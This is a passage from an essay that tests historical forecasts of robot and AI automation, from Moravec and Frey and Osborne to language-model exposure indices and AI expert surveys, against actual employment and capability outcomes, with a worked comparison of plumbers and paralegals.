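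Journalists passed the same expectations on to the public. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* describes a kitchen that experts at the Stanford Research Institute imagined for 2000, where mechanical arms would fetch, cook and serve the food. Other robots would wash the dishes and windows, vacuum the rugs and cut the grass. By 2003, consumers could buy toy dogs that could track a coloured ball and the first frisbee-shaped robots on wheels that vacuumed floors, according to Moravec's (2003) article for *Encyclopædia Britannica*.

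### Counting robots in the 1980s

Factories were using robots by the early 1980s, but many forecasts took no account of how many there were. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) collected some of the more extreme forecasts. One writer expected 10 to 15 million US manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers to be displaced, many of them before 1990. Two others expected 1.5 million robot technicians by that year. That would have meant at least ten technicians per robot, since even the most optimistic industry experts foresaw no more than 150,000 robots.

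Hunt and Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, based their forecast on how many robots manufacturers were likely to sell to each industry. They estimated that US factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and would have 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. They calculated that robots would eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two per robot. The losses would be concentrated in a few occupations. In the car industry, robots would take over 27 to 37% of painters' jobs and 15 to 20% of welders' jobs. Hunt and Hunt expected few layoffs, because enough car workers left voluntarily each year to offset most of the losses.

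The United States had roughly 40,000 robots in 1990, below the bottom of their range. The number had grown about 24% a year, compared with the 30 to 40% they expected. Other forecasts were much further off. The investment analyst Laura Conigliaro had forecast about 122,000 robots, and Joseph Engelberger, who ran the country's leading robot maker, had forecast a growth rate that implied about 150,000. If each robot eliminated two jobs, the total would have been about 80,000 jobs, a tiny fraction of what newspapers had predicted.

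Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University asked which jobs robots could do in principle. They explained that existing robots did repetitive jobs, such as spot welding and spray painting, in workplaces from which engineers could remove almost all variability (Ayres 1981). They expected robots with vision and better feedback to take on inspection, assembly and grinding next. To estimate the effect on jobs, they asked 16 companies that used robots how much of the work in 32 occupations a robot could do.

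Hunt and Hunt reported the conclusion that robots already on sale could theoretically replace about one million factory operators in the United States. Robots with simple sight or touch could replace three million of the eight million operators then employed. This would take at least 20 years, but it was "conceivable" that robots would replace almost all operators by 2025.

That year has passed, and US factories still employ millions of production workers. Manufacturing employment did fall, from about 19.5 million in 1979 to under 13 million in 2025, but imports and older kinds of machinery account for part of the decline. The word "conceivable" also made the forecast almost impossible to disprove. Hunt and Hunt objected at the time that a theoretical estimate for an indefinite future was a poor guide to what workers should train for. The outcome supports their objection. Estimates of what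 robots could do were much less useful for predicting jobs than estimates of how many robots companies were likely to buy, although even those were too high.

### Moravec's timetable

Moravec published the most detailed timetable in the late 1990s. He expected robots to repeat the evolution of the brain in four generations, about a decade apart. *Robots* describes what the later generations would add.

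| Generation | Expected around | Comparable animal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | Seeing and moving well enough to do many programmed jobs |
| Second | 2020 | Mouse | Learning from experience |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | Rehearsing a task in a model of the world before doing it |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Hans Moravec's timetable put movement first and reasoning last, the reverse of what people now use his paradox to predict. He expected a robot that could find its way around a kitchen about thirty years before one that could think like a lawyer.

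The forecast dates depended on computing power. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that rivalling human intelligence would require 100 trillion instructions per second, ten times his 1991 estimate, and gave 2050 as the date.

Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

Moravec had already pushed back his schedule once. In 1991, in *The Universal Robot*, he thought faster computers could make reptile-like sensing and movement possible within a decade. By the end of the 1990s, he had moved that stage to about 2010. In *Communications of the ACM*, Moravec (2003) judged the best robots to be "no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates", but still expected human-scale intelligence before 2050.

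Computers advanced roughly on Moravec's schedule, but robots fell behind it. In 2010 the typical household robot was still a vacuum cleaner, and in 2020 nobody could buy a general-purpose robot that learned new chores. By 2026 AI was settling famous problems in mathematics, fourteen years before he expected the fourth generation of robots, which was supposed to reason. Moravec was too optimistic about movement and too pessimistic about reasoning, so he got the order wrong as well as the dates. A defender could argue that the fourth generation was meant to reason about a physical world it knew at first hand, which language models don't do. Even so, the timetable would have been a poor guide for someone choosing between law school and a plumbing apprenticeship.

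### Pinker's six jobs and Hinton's radiologists

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the forecast in its modern form in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that new intelligent machines would endanger stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come". He gave no date for the first prediction. The second covered at least two decades, so it ran until at least 2014.

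Employment figures give little support to the first half of the prediction. The United States had roughly 150,000 financial analysts around 2000 and more than 300,000 by the early 2020s, though the official category has changed and is much broader than stock analysts. Petrochemical engineers have no separate category, but over the same period the number of chemical engineers fell by about a third while the number of petroleum engineers rose. Changes in those industries seem a more likely cause than software. Parole boards lost work in some states because legislators abolished parole for most new prisoners. Illinois was using statistical tables to advise its parole board in the 1930s, and board members across the country still make the decisions.

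Gardeners, receptionists and cooks all remained numerous after 2014. The US had about a million receptionists in both the mid-1990s and the early 2020s, when it also had more than two million cooks and about a million grounds workers. Pinker was right that these jobs were secure, but the jobs he thought were in danger mostly survived too, so employment alone doesn't confirm the order in which he expected jobs to be automated.

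Pinker's order looks better when judged by what machines can do. By late 2026 AI could do much of a stock analyst's research, while robots could do little of a gardener's or cook's work in an ordinary garden or kitchen. Receptionists are the exception, because Pinker counted answering a question, like lifting a pencil, among the everyday abilities that were hardest to engineer. Language models can now answer questions and book appointments, so a large part of the receptionist's job belonged with the work he expected machines to take over first.

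In November 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. Software has matched or beaten radiologists at reading some kinds of scan. Hinton later said that he had been talking about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. American doctors who began training in radiology in 2016 finished in the early 2020s, when hospitals were short of radiologists.

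This matters for the advice about plumbing because a plumber's advantage over a paralegal also depends on how long desk jobs last. If they last longer than Hinton expects, that advantage could be smaller than it looks, even if robots improve as slowly as he says.

### Which way the forecasts erred

Every forecast in the table that gave a date for robots was too early.

| Forecast | Date due | Outcome | Direction of error |
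|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer is chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | Too early by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines duplicate the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Not before the 2020s | Too early by at least 50 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not yet | Too early by at least 46 years |
| Simon, 1960: people keep rough manual work | 1980 | Correct | None |
| RAND panel, 1964: robots widely used for housework, refuse and sewers | 1979–1990 | Partly true for sewers and refuse, not for housework | Too early |
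| RAND panel, 1964: machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s | Too early by at least 30 years |
| Stanford Research Institute experts, 1966: robots cook and clean at home | 2000 | Only some cleaning | Too early by at least 26 years |
| Ayres and Miller, early 1980s: robots could replace almost all factory operators | 2025 | Millions still employed | Too early, though hedged |
| Hunt and Hunt, 1983: 50,000–100,000 US robots | 1990 | About 40,000 | Slightly too early |
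| Pinker, 1994: gardeners, receptionists and cooks secure | 2014 or later | Correct | None |
| Pinker, 1994: analysts, engineers and parole boards in danger | None | Mostly still employed | Cannot be scored |
| Moravec, late 1990s: general-purpose robots with lizard-like skills | 2010 | Mostly vacuum cleaners | Too early |
| Moravec, late 1990s: human-like reasoning | 2040 | AI solved major mathematical problems by 2026 | Too late, at least for mathematics |
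| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists | 2021, or 2026 | True for some scans, not for the whole job | Too early |

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic about robots. Robots managed most of the chores in Holson's Robot Olympics within months of his setting them. A forecast can be proved too early as soon as its deadline passes, but too late only once the event has happened. No robot can yet do a plumber's whole job, so no predicted date for that can have been proved too late.

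The forecasts about thinking were mostly too early as well, often by decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the lack of a baseline as one reason old forecasts are hard to judge. A crude baseline is to assume that nothing will change. Someone who said in 1960 that no robot would do general housework for the next sixty years would have been more accurate than the RAND panel, the Stanford experts and Moravec. A prediction that no machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics would have looked nearly as good until the early 2020s, but would have been proved wrong within a few years after that.

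## How economists ranked occupations by their tasks

Ayres and Miller's estimate of what robots could do in 32 factory occupations was an early example of a method that economists have since applied to almost every job. The method ranks occupations by how much of their work machines could do. These rankings give vague dates or none, so readers usually treat them as forecasts of the order in which jobs will be automated. Someone who read the best-known ranking of 2013 this way would have expected machines to replace roofers and cooks long before software developers. The rankings of the 2020s instead put computer work near the top and cooking and construction near the bottom.

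The method has four steps:

1. Break each occupation into tasks. Most recent studies take them from O*NET, a US government database that describes about 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations.
2. Judge whether a machine could do each task, or how much it could help. The judge may be an economist, an engineer or, lately, an AI model.
3. Add up the scores within each occupation, giving more weight to the tasks that matter most.
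4. Rank the occupations by their totals.

An occupation's score is Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub> / Σ*w*<sub>i</sub>, where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score of task *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, such as the share of working time it takes up. Some studies instead score whole occupations by their traits, but they still depend on someone's judgment of what machines can do. Most of the disagreement between rankings comes from differences in that judgment, above all in which machine people have in mind.

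Adding up the task scores is also an unreliable way to predict job losses. If software can do nine-tenths of a job, an employer may still need a person for the last tenth, and the number of jobs may not fall at all. Anthropic cites a model by economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment might change only once AI has reached every task in a job.

### Routine and non-routine work

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) classified tasks by whether they were manual or involved handling information, and by whether they were routine. Much of the later research builds on this scheme. A routine task is one that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them. The paper quotes the philosopher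 Michael Polanyi on this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell." Minsky gave a similar explanation of why things that are easy for people are hard for machines.

The two questions give four kinds of work, each with its own forecast.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Handling information** | Record-keeping, calculation, bank telling: computers replace workers | Legal writing, medical diagnosis, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
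| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: little effect either way |

Plumbing is a non-routine manual task, meaning handwork that nobody can reduce to fixed rules because the situation keeps changing. The scheme therefore implied that computers would neither replace plumbers nor help them much, which is a weaker claim than saying that machines will replace plumbers last. In 2003, the scheme implied that people who did abstract work, such as lawyers and managers, had the best prospects, because computers would make information easier for them to get.

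A simple model shows why abstract workers were supposed to gain. Output is

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>,

where *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, *C* is computers, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers are simply added together, so either can do the other's work, and a routine worker can't earn more than the computer that would do the same job costs. Non-routine workers are a separate ingredient. An extra unit of their labour adds β[(*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)/*L*<sub>N</sub>]<sup>1−β</sup> to output, which rises as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. If β is 0.5 and the total of computers and routine labour doubles, each non-routine worker becomes about 41% more productive at the margin. Autor and colleagues left non-routine manual work out of the model because they expected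 computers to have little effect on it.

They then compared the forecasts with American employment from 1960 to 1998, using government job descriptions to measure how much of each kind of task the workforce did. On a scale where each kind averaged 50 in 1960, routine information work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998 and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytical work rose by 6.8 and work involving communication and management by 11.5. Industries that had done more routine work in 1960 also tended to use more computers by 1997, though this explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

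Non-routine manual work fell too, from 50 to 41.3. It fell in every decade and fastest in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, so computers were probably not the main reason. Autor and colleagues treated the decline as neither supporting nor contradicting their account. Manual work that computers couldn't do was shrinking anyway, so work that is hard to automate isn't necessarily secure.

The scheme described the late twentieth century well, but its definition of routine depended on what programmers could do at the time. Once machines could learn from examples, programmers no longer had to write down the rules. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that tasks demanding creativity or complex communication "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and mentioning neural networks in a footnote. By 2026 language models could do a good deal of legal writing. The economists'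 expectation that computers would barely affect non-routine manual work has held up much longer, although driving, one of their examples, is now an exception.

They also found that almost half of the effect of computers on the demand for graduates came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. No ranking based on today's task lists can capture how a plumber's work will have changed by 2040.

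### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Ten years later, Frey and Osborne dropped the test of whether a task was routine. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they argued that with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task except those that required complex perception and handwork, creativity or social intelligence.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne first held a workshop at Oxford with a group of machine-learning researchers. Together they went through the task lists of 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most sure about. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

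Next they described every occupation by nine traits from the government database. Three concerned handwork: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job requires working in cramped spaces. Two concerned creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from the traits. They then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable, with higher probabilities for those whose traits resembled the traits of occupations labelled automatable.

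Occupations with a probability of automation of at least 0.7 employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne called these jobs high-risk and thought machines could automate them "perhaps over the next decade or two", which is a loose forecast of capability dates. They did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, although people often quote the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

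Scores for physical trades varied widely. Electricians got 0.15 and plumbers 0.35, but carpenters got 0.72, roofers 0.90 and restaurant cooks 0.96. Of the 29 construction trades in the ranking, 23 were classed as high risk, including bricklayers, tilers, painters and plasterers. Desk jobs varied just as much. Paralegals got 0.94 and computer programmers 0.48, while software application developers got 0.042, close to writers (0.038) and mathematicians (0.047).

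The most famous study of automation predicted that jobs requiring creativity and social intelligence, not physical work, would be automated last. Machines would first take over most transport, office and factory jobs, along with many service and construction jobs. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, which would gradually expose repair work to automation. Plumbers would therefore be replaced later than paralegals but earlier than software developers.

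Dexterity hardly counted in Frey and Osborne's results, although they expected it to protect jobs. The high-risk occupations required more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones, with average scores of 36 and 22. The low-risk jobs stood out for originality, at 51 against 32, and social skills such as persuasion, at 48 against 32. The dexterity traits were also poor measures of what makes handwork difficult. Autor and colleagues had used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, which they expected machines to take over, whereas Frey and Osborne used it as a sign that a job would be hard to automate.

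Only one of the nine traits, cramped work space, described the place where people work. Roofers work on a different roof every few days, in all weathers, but roofs are rarely cramped, which may partly explain why roofers scored so much higher than plumbers. Frey and Osborne defended the high scores in construction by pointing to prefabrication, which moves some of the building work into factories, where robots can work under controlled conditions. That argument is reasonable for new houses, but it doesn't apply to repairing old roofs, which has to be done on site.

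Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the traits could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but not that those opinions were right. The classifier's results sometimes differed from the labels. For example, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation.

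Frey and Osborne set no firm deadline, so their probabilities are hard to score. Suppose the deadline is 2033, two decades after they wrote, and that by then no machine can do the whole job of an electrician, plumber, carpenter, roofer or restaurant cook. Their average Brier score for the five occupations would be

(0.15² + 0.35² + 0.72² + 0.90² + 0.96²)/5 ≈ 0.48.

Giving each job a 50% chance would score 0.25, which is better. The forecast's score could still improve over the remaining seven years, and the five jobs are a small and unrepresentative sample. Frey and Osborne's prose was more accurate than their numbers. They wrote that the problems of robot perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved in the next decade or two, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% chance that machines could replace roofers.

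### Predictable and unpredictable places

The consultancy McKinsey divided jobs more finely, into about 2,000 work activities. For each activity, its researchers asked whether existing technology had reached the level needed across 18 capabilities, ranging from fine motor skills to producing natural language. They set a higher standard for work in unpredictable settings, a factor Frey and Osborne had barely considered.

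McKinsey Quarterly's *Where machines could replace humans* (2016) estimated that existing technology could automate 78% of the time spent on physical work in predictable places, such as packing goods or welding in a factory, but only 25% in unpredictable places, such as building sites. *These Are the Jobs Least Likely to Go to Robots* (Manyika, Chui and Miremadi, 2016) gave making hotel beds as an example of unpredictable work, because guests throw their pillows in different places and may leave clothes on the bed.

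Where plumbers work is a better guide to how hard plumbing is to automate than any of Frey and Osborne's nine traits. But McKinsey, like Frey and Osborne, did not expect physical work to be automated last. Its estimates implied that work on a building site was slightly easier to automate than programming. It put the potential for automating work that applies expertise, such as coding software, at 18%, and for managing people at 9%.

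McKinsey's researchers also estimated the effects of better technology. If machines could handle unpredictable places as easily as predictable ones, the 25% would rise to 67%. If they understood everyday language as well as a typical person, the share of work they could automate in finance and insurance would rise from 43% to 66%. The language advance came within a few years, while robots still struggle in unfamiliar places. The researchers had identified both of the important advances, but they based their ranking on existing technology, so it couldn't be used to predict which would come first.

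Manyika and colleagues at McKinsey found that existing technology could fully automate only about 5% of occupations, although it could automate 45% of paid activities. The 5% figure is far below Frey and Osborne's 47%, in large part because Frey and Osborne considered what might become possible over a decade or two.

### Scores for language models

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began ranking occupations by their exposure to language models. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) had people and the language model GPT-4 rate each task. Anthropic describes the score as 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed on the task, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Scores tended to be high for jobs that relied on writing and programming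 and low for jobs that relied on science and critical thinking. The ratings reflect models from early 2023, so the low scores for science already look dated.

Other researchers have studied what people use chatbots for. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analyzed large numbers of conversations with Bing Copilot. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports that their results had a correlation of more than 0.7 with Eloundou's scores. Anthropic's measure of observed use, which also incorporates Eloundou's scores, gives a task full weight if people hand it over to Claude and half weight if Claude only assists them.

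Anthropic's ranking is startlingly different from Frey and Osborne's. The table gives the scores of some occupations that appear in both.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013: probability | Anthropic, 2026: share of work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 75%, the highest of all |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Second highest |
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | 67% |
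| Lifeguards | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0 |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 0.79 | 0 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | 0 |

The columns measure different things, so only the order within each is meaningful. Frey and Osborne put cooks far above programmers, whereas Anthropic put cooks far below them. The order changed because the studies considered different technology, not because researchers had learned that cooking is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Anthropic asked about a chatbot.

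Measures of exposure to software give manual work low scores because of how they are defined. A language model can't double the speed at which someone washes dishes, so the task gets a 0 under Eloundou's rule. People also rarely use Claude for dishwashing, so the task falls below Anthropic's usage threshold. Neither score measures what robots can do, so it is a mistake to cite them as evidence that cooks or mechanics are safe from automation.

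Schaal tried to avoid depending on any particular machine. His index is built on Moravec's paradox, and more precisely on Erdil's version of it. Three AI models rated about 19,000 tasks on four questions:

- how much people differ in how well they do the task
- how much training data exists
- how far the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words
- how large an advantage the human brain's way of learning has over a neural network's.

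Schaal weighted the four equally and counted an occupation's core tasks double. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Power-line installers and repairers were among the five least exposed occupations.

This ranking does apply to robots, at least in principle, because Schaal meant it to measure how automatable a task is in the long run. But it can't be used to test Erdil's theory, which has to be checked against what machines turn out to do. Schaal assumed that the factors in Erdil's argument determine which tasks will be easy to automate, scored tasks on those factors, and got an order much like Erdil's. He took this as a sign that he had implemented the theory faithfully, which seems right.

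Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's scores and negatively with Frey and Osborne's. The agreement with Eloundou is weaker support than it looks, because both used AI models to rate the same list of tasks. Language models were also trained on a lot of text claiming that plumbers are safe from automation and office workers are not, and their ratings may reflect that opinion. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in his prompts could also have influenced the results.

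Some earlier rankings did anticipate the change. In 2019 the economist Michael Webb compared job descriptions with the text of patents and concluded that AI, unlike earlier kinds of automation, would mainly affect highly skilled work. Schaal reports that Webb's scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with an AI index that Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021. At the time, there was no obvious way to tell which of the two was better.

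### A plumber and a paralegal

Scoring the same two jobs under each scheme shows how much their ranking depends on the method. Suppose a paralegal spends 70% of the week on legal research and drafting, 20% on filing and organizing documents, and 10% on meeting clients, while a plumber spends 85% of the week finding faults, fitting pipes and travelling, and 15% on quotes and invoices. Small changes to these invented shares would not alter the ranking.

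Under the 2003 scheme, research, drafting and meeting clients count as non-routine information work, so computers make the paralegal more productive for 80% of the week and take over the work done in the other 20%. For the plumber, computers take over the paperwork, which fills 15% of the week, and have little effect on the rest. The scheme has no formula for combining gains and losses, but the paralegal clearly has the better prospects.

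Frey and Osborne reversed this. They labelled plumbers by hand as not automatable and paralegals as automatable, partly because software could already sort more than 570,000 legal documents in two days. Their classifier then estimated the probability of automation at 0.94 for paralegals and 0.35 for plumbers.

In a language-model score, drafting and research might count as 1, organizing documents as 0.5 and meeting clients as 0. The paralegal's score is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.80. The plumber's paperwork counts as 1 and everything else as 0, for a total of 0.15.

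| Method | Plumber | Paralegal | Better prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues, 2003 | 15% replaced, the rest little affected | 20% replaced, 80% made more productive | Paralegal |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 0.35 | 0.94 | Plumber |
| Language-model exposure, 2023 onwards | 0.15 | 0.80 | Plumber |

The order of these two jobs reversed between 2003 and 2013, a decade before ChatGPT, and hasn't changed since. For most other trades, the big change came later. Roofers, for example, looked far more replaceable than software developers in 2013, but look far less replaceable on any score designed for language models.

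The plumber's 0.15 and 0.35 also measure different things. The 0.35 was a rough estimate of the chance that machines could do the whole job. A plumber might welcome the help measured by the 0.15, which is the share of the week in which a chatbot could assist with paperwork.

### What happened to employment

Most of these rankings estimate what technology could do, not whether employers will use it, so employment is an imperfect check on them. But people use the rankings to choose careers, so it matters whether the jobs ranked as most automatable have shrunk.

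Frey and Osborne's ranking was partly right about desk jobs. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of American telemarketers (rated 0.99 for probability of automation) fell by more than half, and the number of bank tellers (0.98) fell by about a third. The number of computer programmers (0.48) fell while the number of software developers (0.042) rose sharply, though some of that was a change of job titles. But the number of paralegals (0.94) grew from roughly 270,000 to 350,000 despite their high score.

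The ranking did badly for physical jobs. The number of restaurant cooks in the United States grew from about one million in 2013 to about 1.4 million in 2023, despite a 0.96 probability of automation, and the number of roofers also grew. No robot on sale in 2023 could do the whole job of a restaurant cook or a roofer at any price, so cost alone doesn't explain why these jobs weren't automated, although McKinsey had pointed out in 2016 that replacing cooks who earned about $10 an hour might not be worth the cost.

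Employment in an occupation can also grow while machines take over part of the work. McKinsey Quarterly gives the example of American cashiers. Bar-code scanners, which shops adopted on a large scale in the 1980s, cut labour costs per store by about 4.5%, yet the number of cashiers grew by an average of more than 2% a year between 1980 and 2013.

There has been much less time to test the language-model rankings. Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no exposure, and found no clear difference in how the two groups' unemployment rates had changed since late 2022. A difference of about one percentage point would have been large enough to detect. Anthropic also reports that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no unusual changes in the mix of occupations up to 2025.

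Young workers may be an exception. Anthropic cites a 2025 study of payroll records in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16%, mostly because firms were hiring fewer of them. Schaal describes another 2025 study, by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, in which firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22% from 2023. In Anthropic's own data, young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

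These results are consistent with AI reaching desk jobs first. The rate at which young people started jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, so the gap opened because hiring fell in exposed occupations, not because demand rose for cooks and mechanics. But the three studies overlap, since they all use Eloundou's scores to decide which jobs are exposed. Other events, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, also affected the same occupations at the same time. None of the studies tests how long manual work will last, because the robots that would replace it have barely reached the market.

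Call centres offer a more direct test, because nearly every method makes a prediction about them. Autor and colleagues classed repetitive customer service as routine, Frey and Osborne gave customer service representatives a 0.55 probability of computerisation, and Anthropic ranks them second among all occupations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarter-end readings in the company's data since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. Because these year-on-year comparisons overlap, they amount to one sustained decline rather than eight separate ones.

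A fall of about 2% a year is small for a job so near the top of the ranking, and it isn't happening everywhere. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers—group*, cites an industry association's figures that the workforce in the Philippines had grown to 1.68 million. AI may have contributed to that growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries "when language can be traded more seamlessly". If so, some of the jobs that disappeared from rich countries went to people in poorer ones, who do the work with the help of software.

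## What surveys of AI experts predicted for physical and mental tasks

The economists' rankings suggested an order but gave few dates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for dates in three large surveys since 2016, and they often expected manual tasks to be automated before mental ones. In 2023 the researchers thought a machine would probably be able to wire a new house by 2040, write a good machine-learning paper by 2042 and routinely prove publishable theorems by 2045. By late 2026 AI was proving such theorems, but no robot could wire a new house.

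### How the surveys arrive at a date

In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take a survey, and 352 of them (21%) responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey drew 738 responses from researchers who had published at the same conferences, a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). For the third survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

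Response rates this low are normal for large surveys of specialists, but respondents may differ from non-respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared random samples of both groups from 2023 and found that people in industry and highly cited people were less likely to respond. Citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI, which is mildly reassuring.

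These are mostly machine-learning venues, so probably few of the respondents build robots, which is a bigger problem for forecasts about robots. Toby Walsh surveyed both roboticists and other AI experts for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Grace and colleagues report that, on a question about human-level AI, his median roboticist answered 2065 and his median AI expert 2061. Their own respondents said 2057. So roboticists don't seem much more pessimistic in general, though they might still have given different answers about laundry.

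Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a task. Half of them name the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others give the probability that it will be possible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and average the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*),

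where *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the task being possible by year *t*. The median date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%.

A median date can conceal a lot of disagreement. If three respondents are certain of 2030, 2040 and 2120 respectively, the average curve jumps to one-third in 2030 and two-thirds in 2040. The median date is then 2040, although the mean of their answers is 2063.

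Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging the curves require judgment. The forecasts also depend on the form of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave probabilities for set periods put HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts combines the two groups because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

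Survey respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", which in 2022 and 2023 meant that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition is quite generous, since a task could be feasible before anyone had done it. The estimates are forecasts of capability, not of when homes or hospitals will use the machines.

### Dates for eleven tasks and jobs

| Task or job | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Status in late 2026 |
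|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Robots fold it, but apparently not yet that fast |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | 2024 | 2027 | By 2033 | No known demonstration |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | 2035 or later | About 2035 | Driverless on some routes |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | No |
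| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 | No |
| **Mental** | | | | |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 | By 2033 | Yes, since 2021 |
| Write a story good enough for the bestseller list | 2049 | 2032 | By 2033 | Unclear |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Yes |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Yes, in 2026 |
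| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | Not asked | Not asked | 2042 | Probably |
| Do an AI researcher's job | 2096–2140, depending on region | After 2053 | After 2053 | Not the whole job |

Most of the 2016 and 2023 dates come from the averaged curves. The exact 2022 dates, from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, are medians of respondents' own answers. The two methods can differ by several years. For theorems in the 2016 survey, the averaged curve gave 2059, while the median of individual answers was 2066. So the change from 2037 to 2045 for theorems doesn't mean that researchers became more pessimistic.

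Two entries in the last column need explaining. The bestseller task is about quality rather than sales, so a place on the bestseller list doesn't show that it has been achieved. For the machine-learning paper, "feasible" requires only that a lab could get its agents to run a publishable study, and a lab whose agents can solve a Millennium Prize Problem very probably could.

### Too late on mathematics, too early on laundry

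The largest errors measurable so far are on mental tasks, which AI did earlier than the experts predicted. Their dates for proving publishable theorems were too late by about 33 years in the 2016 survey, 11 years in the 2022 survey and 19 years in the 2023 survey. Their 2023 date for solving a famous open problem was 24 years too late.

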